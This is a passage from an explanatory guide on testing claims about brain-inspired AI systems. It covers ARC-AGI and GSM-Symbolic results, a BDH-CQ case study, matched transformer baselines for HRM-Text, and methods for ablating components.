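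A lower score under a changed rule does not show that a model only recites. Most people who understand addition would also be slower and less accurate in base 9, so the model should be compared with people working under the same change. The change can also require a skill unrelated to the reasoning being tested. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) raised this objection to letter puzzles that use a shuffled alphabet. They attributed GPT-4's failures to trouble counting positions in the new alphabet, and found that it could solve the puzzles when it could write and run code to count.

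Rewording is a milder change, since the rule remains the same. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 grade-school problems from GSM8K into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, and made 50 versions of each. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names. A harder variant added an irrelevant remark to each problem, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis.

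The evidence from simple rewording is weaker than it looks. In *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argued that chance could account for many of the declines in individual models' scores, and that the new versions tend to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. In the kiwi problem, a reader might reasonably suspect that the small kiwis should not count, because every detail in a school exercise usually matters. People get distracted by irrelevant details too, so without human results on the same problems, the models' errors are evidence against careful reasoning but not against human-like reasoning.

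The results of 2023 and 2024 are also a poor guide to current models, which can solve far harder problems that are new to them. First Proof (2026) tests AI systems on a new batch of research mathematics problems in each round. In October, it gave five systems 24 hours and no human help, and it released the problems and the human solutions only after testing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems by itself, and ProofCouncil, a system that academics built around the same model, solved nine. They are unlikely to have scored this well by remembering these solutions. The only system built on an openly available model solved none, so the result does not extend to AI systems in general.

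### Asking more than once

A system can get a single answer right by luck. If it has the right rule, it should also be right on a second try and on a close variant of the question. A tester can therefore ask each question several times, in slightly different versions, and count it as solved only when every answer is right.

Under this stricter score, a system that always solves 97% of the questions and never solves the rest scores 97% however many times the tester asks each one. A system with a 97% chance of being right on each try at every question is right five times in a row on only $0.97^5$, or 86%, of them. Testers cannot tell from this score alone whether a system has a small risk of error on every question or is seriously unreliable on a few, so they should report how many questions it got right always, sometimes and never.

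Variants can be easier than the original problem as well as harder. HRM can solve extremely difficult Sudokus but fails on some that are almost complete, which is hard to reconcile with a general method for solving them.

Repeating a question is pointless for some systems. BDH-CQ gave identical output whenever Engdahl and colleagues sent it an identical request. But when they changed only the task names and the grouping of the ConceptARC tasks, its first answer differed for 38 of the 480 test inputs, though the total score stayed almost the same.

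### ARC-AGI at the end of 2026

The strongest systems now score close to the ceiling on the first two versions of ARC-AGI. OpenAI announced in December 2025 that its GPT-5.2 Pro had passed 90% on version 1. When ARC Prize published the results of its 2025 contest, the best commercial model it had verified on version 2 scored 37.6%, and a system built around another model scored 54%. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, reports that GPT-5.2 then passed 53%. In 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won the contest with 91.25% on hidden tasks. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that the evaluation was offline, so the system could not use a commercial model over the internet. Faisal also reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard.

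Version 3 stayed difficult for AI systems for less than a year. At its launch in March, ARC Prize (2026) put the best systems below 1%. The score compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with a human baseline, and 100% means the system finishes every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on the semi-private games under standard conditions and 99.9% under others. Faisal reports that by December the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% and 100%, respectively. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led under standard conditions, with 81.2%.

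The two conditions differ in what the model can remember. In the standard condition, it can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the other, the software also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold gain for an earlier model to these features. This matters when testing a system with a brain-inspired memory, because ordinary software for storing past work can add dozens of points.

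Human results vary more than the usual figure of 100% suggests. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that two people tested the private tasks of version 1 and scored 97% and 98%. For version 2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two solved it. The tasks are therefore solvable, but a typical person may not solve them all. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates from a chart of the results that the average participant solved 53% or less of the semi-private tasks they attempted. This rough estimate is a better guide to typical human performance than 100%.

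The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 tested about 500 people without selecting them for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who tried one game solved it, but only six of twelve solved another. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, so it leaves out the people who got stuck. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize regards this as meaningful progress but not as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals. A fourth version, meant to test the ability to invent ideas, is due in early 2027.

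### A worked case: BDH-CQ

BDH-CQ is far from the top of these rankings, but it is a good case for applying the whole procedure. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* presented it as a sign that nonverbal reasoning might be a step toward "human-like intelligence". Its developers, Engdahl and colleagues, report a narrower main result. The system solved 118 of the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 (29.5% pass@2) at $0.00070 per task, based on 0.85 seconds of work per task on a processor that costs $3 an hour. Elsewhere in the same paper, they list $0.00265 per task for the same score, almost four times as much, so the exact cost is uncertain, though low in either case.

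The set-up is well suited to testing whether a system can find a rule from examples, because BDH-CQ first sees the demonstrations of the evaluation tasks during the test, whereas HRM trains on them. It is harder to tell how unfamiliar the rules are, because BDH-CQ's training mixture contains the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, ConceptARC, several collections of generated ARC-style puzzles and examples that Pathway curated privately, along with altered copies of all of these. Training on similar puzzles is legitimate, but it means BDH-CQ began the test with a lot of experience of the format and probably of many of the operations.

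Because the evaluation tasks have been public online since 2019, some training puzzles may closely resemble them, and the developers may have used scores on them to decide which version to keep. Engdahl and colleagues say that no demonstrations from these tasks went into training, but outsiders cannot search the private training examples for near-duplicates. Auditors from Bielik AI and New York University, who are also co-authors of the paper, reproduced the 29.5% score without access to the model's parameters. Such an audit can confirm how many tasks the model solved, but not whether they were new to it. A score on the semi-private tasks would be much stronger evidence.

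ConceptARC can show whether the system applies a rule consistently, because each task has three test inputs that follow the same rule. BDH-CQ solved 77.9% of the inputs, but it solved all three in only 59.4% of the tasks. In 52 of the 160 tasks, it solved one or two inputs and failed the rest. The gap was widest for copying, where it solved 19 of 30 inputs but only two of ten complete tasks. A solver that has found the right rule and can carry it out should solve all three inputs. ConceptARC is also on the list of training data, so BDH-CQ was inconsistent even on a collection that it may have practised.

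The most informative tests are those that Engdahl and colleagues generated after they had frozen the model. They showed BDH-CQ small cases of a rule and tested it on larger ones:

- Extending a line to the edge of the grid: demonstrations covered distances of one to three cells, and all 48 answers were right at distances up to eight.
- Sorting bars by length: demonstrations had two to four bars. BDH-CQ was nearly perfect with five, but got 29 of 36 answers right with six, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight.
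- Recolouring cells inside nested frames: demonstrations had one to three frames. Accuracy was nearly perfect with four and fell to 29 of 36 with five.

The sorting and nesting failures have different causes. On sorting tasks with eight bars, only 3 of 24 answers had the right dimensions, whereas wrong answers on nesting tasks with five frames usually differed from the correct grid by one misjudged frame. On a set of 24 inputs, adding a full-size demonstration raised the number of right answers from 19 to 24 for nesting and from 0 to 13 for sorting. BDH-CQ could therefore carry out the deeper nesting but did not always extend the rule to it without an example, while long sorts remained difficult even with one.

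In a harder test, the number of markers in a grid determined how far down the solver had to shift an object. BDH-CQ solved 12 of 40 tasks when the demonstrations included the number in the test input, but none of 120 when they did not, including 40 in which the missing number lay between two demonstrated ones. That looks more like recalling particular cases than using a rule about number, though the low score on demonstrated numbers suggests that the whole exercise was hard for it.

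None of these sizes appeared in the demonstrations, but BDH-CQ may have seen them in training. Pathway has not published its full training recipe, so a line eight cells long may be routine for the system. The wording of a puzzle set can also matter as much as the operation. BDH-CQ solved 80% to 100% of the gravity puzzles written by people but only 2.9% of those written by a language model. The evidence supports a limited version of the reasoning claim. BDH-CQ can learn some unfamiliar tasks from a few examples and extend certain operations beyond them, but it does so unevenly, and the public score does not show how much those tasks differ from its training.

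That score also doesn't show that the brain-inspired memory was necessary. Vakde reached 44% on the same public set with a small, ordinary transformer, after training it for an hour and a half on one graphics card. The two scores are not directly comparable, because Vakde's model trained on the demonstrations of the evaluation tasks and BDH-CQ did not. A fair comparison would give both designs the same data and the same kind of access to the test.

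## Comparing the system with conventional baselines

A high score on good held-out puzzles is hard to interpret by itself, because an ordinary network might score just as well. Testers need several baselines, since each can rule out a different explanation for the score.

### Four kinds of baseline

A trivial baseline sees only part of the input or follows a fixed rule, and it shows how much of the score requires no reasoning. One example is the network that solved RAVEN puzzles from the answer choices alone. For grid puzzles, the baseline can be a program that returns the test input unchanged. If a puzzle changes five cells of a 100-cell grid, that program gets 95% of the cells right, so a system's accuracy per cell means little unless it is compared with the program's.

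Testing a simple network on the same task shows whether the task needs a special design. The usual choice is a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, with no attention, loops or memory. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, found that these networks could solve relational tasks taken from psychology, although researchers have often presumed that they fail at such tasks. In a relational task, the answer depends on how the items relate and not on what they are, as in picking the odd one out from shapes the network has never seen. With conventional training, the networks also generalised on a task where, according to an earlier published proof, multilayer perceptrons could never generalise to unfamiliar symbols. A proof of this kind holds only under its assumptions about the network and its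 training.

Tong and Pehlevan complain that the presumption has led to a "zoo of alternatives" meant to give networks relational abilities. Their own tasks are small and artificial, so the result doesn't suggest that a multilayer perceptron could solve ARC-AGI. But before crediting a brain-inspired module with relational reasoning, a designer should show that a plain network fails on the same task.

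A matched baseline, which lacks only the brain-inspired part, tests whether that part contributes to the system's performance. HRM's developers used a transformer as this baseline, and ARC Prize later did the same.

Comparing the system with the best current general model shows whether the ability is rare. The general model will usually be far larger and trained on different data, so this comparison cannot test the component claim. It can refute the claim that conventional AI cannot do the task, provided the general model is up to date. In a May 2026 press release, Sapient Intelligence (2026), the company behind HRM, still compared HRM's ARC-AGI results with those of DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3, which were leading models in June 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro had overtaken all three by the time of the release.

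### Matching size, computation and data

A matched baseline should have the same number of parameters as the system, use the same amount of computation and learn from the same data. If only one of the two models reuses its parameters, the baseline cannot match the system on all three.

For example, HRM-Text, the language model built on HRM's design, does four times as much computation per token (a word or part of a word) as a 32-layer transformer of the same size. According to its model card, Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B*, it has a fast and a slow stack of 16 layers each. For every token, it runs the fast stack three times and the slow stack once, then repeats the sequence. These eight runs add up to 128 layers of computation, whereas the transformer runs each of its 32 layers once.

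By a standard estimate, a transformer with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations to process a token and another $4N$ to trace the error back, so training on $D$ tokens takes $6ND$ operations. HRM-Text processes each token in eight runs that each use half the parameters, which takes $2N \times 4 = 8N$ operations. It traces the error back through only the last five runs, which takes $4N \times 2.5 = 10N$. The total is $18ND$, three times as much as for the transformer. HRM-Text has one billion parameters and trained on 60 billion tokens (40 billion different ones, some of them repeated). These figures give the following options for a matched transformer.

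| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | Operations per token when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text | 1 billion | 60 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 8 billion |
| Transformer with the same size and data | 1 billion | 60 billion | 0.4 × 10²¹ | 2 billion |
| Transformer with the same size and training computation | 1 billion | 180 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 2 billion |
| Transformer with the same data and training computation | 3 billion | 60 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 6 billion |

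Even the three-billion-parameter transformer does a quarter less computation than HRM-Text when it answers. A transformer would need four billion parameters to match HRM-Text on this as well, but the two would then differ again in training computation.

Whether the baseline matches the system in size or in training computation can reverse the result. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 language models, some of which ran a block of layers two, four or eight times. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicted text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as an ordinary model with one billion. It would therefore beat an ordinary model of the same size but lose to one trained with the same computation. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) recommends making both comparisons. The result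 may also depend on whether the test measures text prediction or reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier work in which looped models did worse than ordinary models on text prediction and factual knowledge but equalled or beat them on reasoning tests.

The choice of baseline can change which part of a system appears to explain its performance. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* compares HRM with networks of roughly the same size on Sudoku. A transformer that makes a single pass did much worse than HRM, but a transformer that updates a single state 16 times, with no division into levels, solved slightly more puzzles than HRM did. Most of HRM's advantage over the single-pass transformer therefore seems to come from repeated updates rather than from its two levels.

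Matching computation can also mean training the models on different amounts of data. In one comparison in *LoopFormer* (2026), the looped model trained for 34,000 steps and its rivals for 50,000, so it saw about eight billion fewer tokens. If such a model does worse, the cause may be its design or the smaller amount of data. *SMELT* (2026) partly avoids this trade-off by using mixtures of experts, models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Designers can then adjust size and computation separately, and *SMELT* matches its looped and ordinary models on both, as well as on the memory they need for earlier text.

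A comparison can still be unfair when the baseline uses exactly as much computation as the system being tested. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) compares a looped language model with a 48-layer transformer that needs the same computation to answer. On a grammar test, the looped model scored 76.2 and the transformer 70.8. But extra depth hurt the ordinary transformers, which had little training data, and the shallowest of them scored 75.2. The looped model therefore beat the best conventional model by only about one point. A tester should report the best conventional model that needs no more computation than the system, as well as the one that needs the same amount.

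### Matching tuning and attempts

Designers tend to spend more time tuning their own system than the baselines, which can make their system score higher even if its design is no better. Tuning means trying out settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each error changes the parameters.

A well-known case of this comes from language modelling before transformers took over, when researchers published a series of new recurrent networks, each apparently better than the last. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) used a large automatic search to tune several designs, including the long short-term memory network (LSTM) from the 1990s. The well-tuned LSTM outperformed the newer designs and set records on two standard collections of text. These models are now only of historical interest, but the problem was not specific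 to them.

The remedy is to give every model the same number of trial runs, over equally wide ranges of settings, and to choose the settings on data separate from the final test. The chosen settings may differ between models, because the best learning rate for one design can be bad for another. *Loop Before You Leap* uses short trial runs to select a learning rate for each depth. *SMELT* similarly gives the ordinary and looped models each the ratio of depth to width that suits it.

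The models should also have the same number of attempts per question, including attempts that never appear in the results. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* explains that HRM solves many altered copies of each ARC-AGI task, converts its answers back to the original colours and orientation, and takes a majority vote. If a system has a 60% chance of being right on each copy and its errors are independent, a majority of five copies will be right 68% of the time. An equally good baseline that answers once would score eight points lower, so it needs the same copies and the same vote.

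### HRM-Text and the transformer trained beside it

Wang and colleagues trained HRM-Text, the most ambitious use of HRM's design so far, in 46 hours for about $1,500. It scores 60.7% on MMLU, which covers many subjects; 81.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI; and 82.2% on DROP, which combines reading with counting and arithmetic. On mathematics, it scores 84.5% on GSM8K and 56.2% on the harder MATH.

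The HRM-Text paper's main comparison is with six open models that used 96 to 432 times as much training computation. These models differ from HRM-Text in data, training objective and design, so the comparison cannot show which of the three explains the difference in results. The paper also includes a much more useful comparison, with a one-billion-parameter transformer trained on the same data mixture with the same amount of computation.

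A language model normally learns to predict every token, including those in the question. Wang and colleagues first trained models to predict only the answer. They then also let each token in the question draw on the tokens after it as well as those before it. The table shows average scores over their eight tests.

| Training method | Transformer | HRM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict question and answer | 41.9 | 51.5 | 9.6 |
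| Predict the answer only | 57.6 | 62.3 | 4.7 |
| Predict the answer only, with the whole question visible at once | 65.3 | 73.4 | 8.1 |

The new training method raises the transformer's score by about 23 points, and HRM's design adds between 5 and 10. Part of the 23-point gain has little to do with reasoning. With the ordinary objective, the transformer scored 39.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which random guessing would score 50%. It had probably not learned to give answers in the required form.

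With both changes, the transformer averages 65.3, higher than five of the six open models in the headline comparison. So an ordinary transformer with the same data and training method gets most of the apparent saving in computation without the brain-inspired design.

Nobody knows how much of the saving is due to the data, because every model in these experiments was trained on the same mixture. To find out, someone would have to train both designs on a second mixture, such as ordinary web text, with the same objective and amount of computation. There is some reason to expect a large effect. Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) describe HRM-Text's data in *Mimir* as dominated by multiple-choice tasks, which is also the format of MMLU and ARC-Challenge. They trained a model of HRM-Text's design on a different mixture and got better results, but their model was also larger and trained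 for longer, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of the data either.

Direct copying from the tests explains little of HRM-Text's performance. Wang and colleagues found that nearly a third of the DROP questions overlapped almost entirely with text in the training data, but HRM-Text still scored 81.1% on the questions with no overlap. This check only detects shared wording, so it would miss extensive training on similar questions.

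HRM's design does seem to help. A three-billion-parameter transformer with the same data and training computation came within 1.5 points of HRM-Text on ARC-Challenge, but was 4 points behind on MMLU and 9 on GSM8K. Looping alone may not be enough to produce this advantage. On DROP, a looped transformer without the two levels scored 76.2%, compared with 75.3% for the ordinary one-billion-parameter transformer and 82.2% for HRM-Text. The pattern on Sudoku was different. These differences would be more convincing if Wang and colleagues had repeated the training from different random starting values. They also list only one learning rate and don't describe searching for the best one for the transformers.

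A smaller experiment had a less favourable result. In *CosmicFish-HRM*, Lakkapragada (2026) put an HRM core inside a language model with 83 million parameters. It scored 26.2% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, while an earlier 90-million-parameter model in the same series, without the core, scored 27.9%. Lakkapragada suspects that the core takes up too much of such a small model. The models are only loosely matched and the difference is small, but the result doesn't suggest that adding an HRM core automatically improves a model.

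### Who verified the scores

Sapient Intelligence attributes HRM-Text's scores to "an independent April 2026 verification". Neither the press release nor the paper names the verifier, and the scores are the same as those Wang and colleagues report themselves, so readers cannot check whether the verification was independent.

The press release and the paper also differ on how the model works. According to the release, HRM-Text adjusts the depth of its reasoning to the complexity of the task. Wang and colleagues say they left out the part of HRM that does this, so HRM-Text runs the same eight steps for every token.

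Schneider-Kamp and colleagues, most of them at the University of Southern Denmark, later ran HRM-Text for comparison with their own model. It scored 58.7% on MMLU, 82.2% on ARC-Challenge, 78.1% on DROP, 84.8% on GSM8K and 56.0% on MATH. The largest difference from the published scores is four points, on DROP, so the published scores are broadly right. HRM-Text scored zero on a programming test, which is unsurprising because, according to its model card, it was not trained on code.

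The rivals' scores were reproduced much less closely. Wang and colleagues list 34.2% on MATH for the open model Qwen 3.5 2B, but Schneider-Kamp and colleagues measured 55.7%, which reduces HRM-Text's lead over it from 22 points to 0.3. For Ouro 1.4B, a looped language model, the MATH score rises from 22.4% to 51.6%, while the GSM8K score falls from 78.9% to 63.5%. Wang and colleagues took rivals' scores from the original papers where they could, and different prompts or scoring rules may account for much of the discrepancy. A tester should rerun every model under the same conditions, including those with published scores.

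### Do conventional models only match patterns?

Claims about neuro-inspired systems often depend on a contrast with conventional models. In a press release, Sapient Intelligence describes its competitors as models that learn "statistical patterns from internet-scale datasets" and presents HRM-Text as fundamentally different. The contrast is weak even by the company's own account, since the same press release describes HRM-Text as learning "similarities and patterns" from structured tasks. HRM-Text also uses transformers for both of its stacks and generates its answers one token at a time.

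The stronger premise, that conventional models can only match patterns, is hard to maintain after the mathematical results of 2026. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid with unit spacing have 12 such pairs. Larger grids with a suitable spacing do better, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than such grids. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that beat the grids by a factor that grows like a fixed power of $n$.

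Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* (Hulick, 2026) also reports that the result is correct. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics and no software to guide its proof search. According to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found "exciting in itself".

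The model could not have remembered this proof, because nobody had written it before. Imitating the consensus would have led it the wrong way, since most mathematicians believed the conjecture and were trying to prove it. The model did recombine known techniques from algebraic number theory and discrete geometry, but human mathematicians also work this way. If recombining known techniques to settle an open question counts as pattern matching, then hardly anything a neuro-inspired system does on grid puzzles could count as reasoning.

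One success does not show how often the model fails, or that it reasons as people do. In the Chinese-language report *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动*, Nan Boyi (2026) writes that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, attributed the success to the model's persistence with approaches that people would have given up on, and stressed that human researchers were still involved. The proof is also not evidence about small transformers like those trained beside HRM-Text. But it shifts the burden of proof to the makers of a neuro-inspired system. If they claim that a conventional rival only matches patterns, they have to show it by running both systems on the same held-out tests.

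### Testing the claim of efficiency

Makers of a small system can reasonably reply that they never meant to compete with the largest models, and that doing nearly as well with a tiny fraction of the resources is an achievement. Chollet even defines intelligence as a kind of efficiency. But the claim that a system is efficient is narrower than the claim that it reasons like a human, and it needs its own test.

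The makers first have to say which resource the system saves, since saving one can mean using more of another. HRM-Text can fit into about 0.6 gigabytes of memory, so it would run on a phone, but it saves less time than one would expect from its size. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues found that their model of the same design runs about as fast as an ordinary model with as many layers as theirs executes, counting a layer again each time it repeats.

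A tester can then measure how much computation the design saves by training conventional models with increasing amounts of computation, on the same data and with the same objective, until one reaches the system's score. Suppose HRM-Text scores 84.5% on GSM8K with $10^{21}$ operations, and well-tuned transformers first reach this score with $3 \times 10^{21}$. The design would then reduce computation by a factor of three, which would be impressive but far less than the factor of 432 in the headline comparison. The tester should repeat this at several scores, because savings found in small models may disappear in large ones.

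A cost comparison should include the cost of training data generated by other models. Some of HRM-Text's training data consists of answers from larger reasoning models, with their written reasoning removed, and the $1,500 does not cover the cost of producing them. This omission matters a great deal in a comparison with a model trained on raw text, but less in a comparison with a transformer trained on the same data, because both benefit equally from the answers.

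Sapient Intelligence also compares its model with the brain, which its chief executive says runs on 20 watts and learns from the equivalent of about a billion tokens. By that estimate, HRM-Text was trained on 40 times as much text as a person learns from. Even equal figures would not show that the model reasons like a person, because two learners can consume the same amount and reach their answers in entirely different ways.

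## Removing and replacing the brain-inspired parts

Comparing a neuro-inspired system with a matched transformer shows whether it does better than a conventional system. But the two usually differ in several ways, and the component claim is about only one of them. Ablation separates these differences by changing one part at a time. The example is again the imaginary system from the test plan, which solves grid puzzles with a memory module modelled on the hippocampus.

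### How to run an ablation

1. List everything that could affect the score, including parts that the makers do not advertise. For the imaginary system, these might be the memory module, the altered copies of training puzzles, the number of passes through the network, a vote over several answers, and a small program that repairs malformed grids.
2. Remove each part in turn, train the rest from random starting values, and tune each version as carefully as the full system.
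3. Replace each part with a plain one that has as many parameters and does as much computation, and train again.
4. Remove or replace parts in pairs, at least where two parts might do the same work.
5. Run every version several times on the same held-out puzzles and report all the results.

A system's unadvertised parts can improve its performance more than its brain-inspired design does. In HRM-Text, the new training method raised the transformer's average score by more than the brain-inspired design did. ARC Prize's ablations of the original HRM tested its refinement loop and its use of altered copies of the puzzles, as well as its two levels.

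Removing a module without replacing it can mislead because it also makes the network smaller. If a hippocampus-like memory module holds 2 million of a system's 10 million parameters, the network without it is a fifth smaller and might do worse for that reason. Replacing the module with an ordinary layer of 2 million parameters restores the size but leaves the system without any memory. A third version should therefore replace it with a plain memory, such as a list of the network's most recent states. Suppose the system scores 30% with the module removed, 33% with the ordinary layer, 41% with the plain memory and 42% with the original module. The makers could then say that memory helps, but they could credit only one percentage point to imitating the hippocampus.

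### Switching a part off or training without it

A quicker method is to switch the part off in the finished system without retraining it. This shows whether that particular network relies on the part, while retraining without the part shows whether a network needs it to do equally well. A network may do worse when the part is switched off, even though it might have learned to do equally well without it.

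| Switching the part off | Retraining without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls | Score falls | The network uses the part and cannot learn to do as well without it |
| Score falls | Score holds up | The network uses the part, but the rest can learn to do the same job |
| Score holds up | Score falls | The part helps only during training, or other parts compensate when it is off |
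| Score holds up | Score holds up | The part does nothing for this score, or another part duplicates it |

Switching off the memory module may lower the score even though a network built without it does just as well. The makers can then claim that their network uses the module, but not that the module explains why their system beats others.

Switching off a part can also make it look more important than it is. The usual method is to set the part's output to zero. If that output normally lies between 4 and 6, the later layers have never received a zero, and the network may fail because the input is unfamiliar. A better method is to substitute the part's average output, or its output on a different puzzle. This removes the information about the current puzzle but keeps the numbers in their normal range.

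Compensation has the opposite effect and hides a part's contribution. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) switched off attention layers, which pass information between tokens, while a language model was recalling facts. A later layer often changed its output to make up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training and so teaches a network to cope with missing units.

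Suppose a part adds 10 points to the network's internal score for the right answer, but when the part is off, a later layer adds 7 points more than usual. The final score drops by only 3, and a tester who looks only at that drop will underrate the part. The tester can correct for this by holding the later layer at its original output while the part is off, or by switching off the part and the later layer together.

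### Parts that depend on each other

A part's value can depend on which other parts are present. Suppose a tester has trained the system with only the memory module, with only the altered training puzzles, with both, and with neither.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 20% | 38% |
| With A | 22% | 44% |

A adds 2 points alone and 6 points beside B. The difference between these gains is called the interaction. With $s_0$ for the score with neither part, $s_A$ and $s_B$ for the scores with one, and $s_{AB}$ for the score with both,

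$$I = s_{AB} - s_A - s_B + s_0 = 44 - 22 - 38 + 20 = 4.$$

A tester who only removes single parts from the full system would credit A with 6 points and B with 22. These sum to 28, although the two parts together add only 24, because both figures include the interaction. The clearest report gives A's value with and without B. If a single figure is necessary, the tester can average each part's two values, which gives 4 points for A and 20 for B, for a total of 24. This average is known as the Shapley value.

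Parts that duplicate each other produce a negative interaction. For example, a system with two memory stores might score 20% with neither, 40% with either one alone, and 42% with both. Removing both stores lowers the score by 22 points, but removing either one lowers it by only 2, so a tester who only removes one at a time might conclude that memory hardly matters.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Eight parts make 28 pairs and 256 possible versions of the system, so a tester has to choose the pairs that matter most. Interactions are also hard to measure, because each one combines the chance errors of four scores. With 400 puzzles, one run of each version and independent errors, the 4-point interaction in the example would have a standard error of about 4.5 points.

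An interaction between parts of the system can test a brain-inspired account more precisely than a drop in the score can. If the makers say that their memory works by storing what a cortex-like network sends to it, the memory should help much more with that network than with an ordinary one in its place.

### Why "every module helps" is weak evidence

Accuracy can fall after every removal even when no part of a system imitates the brain, so these drops alone don't support the theory behind a brain-inspired design. *When Language Models Meet NeuroGraphs* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes BrainAgent, a system that classifies people from brain scans, for example as autistic or not. One module calculates statistics about the connections between brain regions, one looks up neuroscience literature, one finds similar earlier cases, and one makes the language model check its conclusion. None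 of them imitates the brain, and the system's name refers only to its subject. Li and colleagues removed each module in turn, with two language models and four collections of scans, and accuracy fell every time.

Removing a part should lower the score of any system whose designers kept the parts that worked. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* reports this for a simulated Mars rover benchmark with agents named after ordinary jobs. Decision accuracy fell from 73.4% to 66.6% without the terrain agent. A similar drop after removing a brain-inspired part therefore cannot favour a brain-inspired explanation over an ordinary one.

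Together, the modules can improve a model's accuracy even when the complete system does no better than a trivial rule. With DeepSeek v3.2, one of the two models in the ablation, BrainAgent classified 61.5% of the scans correctly in a test for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Without the modules, the same model labelled everyone as having ADHD, which was correct for about 38% of them. A rule that labels everyone healthy would therefore score 62%, about the same as BrainAgent. With Gemini 3.1, BrainAgent beat that rule, scoring 69.5%.

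BrainAgent's results also show why extra attempts belong on the list of parts. On the autism scans, its score with DeepSeek rises from 58.5% for one answer to 86.2% for the best of three (pass@3). But there are only two possible labels, so three random guesses would include the right one 87.5% of the time.

A drop in the score also doesn't show what the missing part does. Neuroscientists have long inferred the function of a brain region from the abilities people or animals lose when it is damaged. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried this method on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that was used in early home computers and that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip running three video games, disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked whether each game still started.

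Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game when disabled. The chip's transistors carry out small, general operations, such as adding binary digits, and one game may need an operation that the others do not. By the logic of a lesion study, however, a transistor that stops only Donkey Kong might wrongly count as a "Donkey Kong transistor".

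A tester can make the same mistake with a network module that its makers call a planner. If the network fails long puzzles without the module, it needs the module for those puzzles, but the module may only be tracking the size of the grid. The comparison with the chip has limits, because a transistor is a very small unit and a module is a large one with a stated job. That job makes a better test possible, since a tester can predict which puzzles should become harder without the module, which should not, and what the wrong answers should look like. As Jonas and Kording did, the tester can also try the method first on a system whose workings are known, such as a small network with hand-set parameters.

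In *VeriTrace*, Zhao, Long and colleagues (2026) looked for specific failures of this kind in an agent that researches questions online. The agent has three feedback loops based on ideas from cognitive science, which they treat as "design vocabulary" and not as a claim of equivalence. One loop interprets each finding using what the agent has already established. Without it, the agent stopped searching when its store of findings looked full, whether or not it had resolved the question. Another loop compares search results with expectations, and without it the agent searched more but did not improve in proportion. The third revises how the agent frames the question, and removing it noticeably hurt performance on harder, error-prone questions. These failures fit what each loop does much better than a general decline would. They are not evidence that the agent reasons like a person, because a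 plain engineering description of the loops predicts the same failures.

### Controls for systems built from prompts

When the brain-inspired part is a passage of text, the tester can rewrite it and run the system again without retraining. Three controls are useful, and each removes something different.

- **Neutral names.** Keep the steps, the length of the prompts and the number of calls to the model, but drop the brain vocabulary. A "default-mode lens" becomes "adviser 4", with instructions of the same length in ordinary words. If the score stays the same, the vocabulary contributes nothing.
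- **A different division of labour.** Keep the number of roles but base them on something other than the brain, such as an editor, an accountant, a diplomat and a novelist. If this works equally well, dividing the work may help, but the brain's way of dividing it has no special value.
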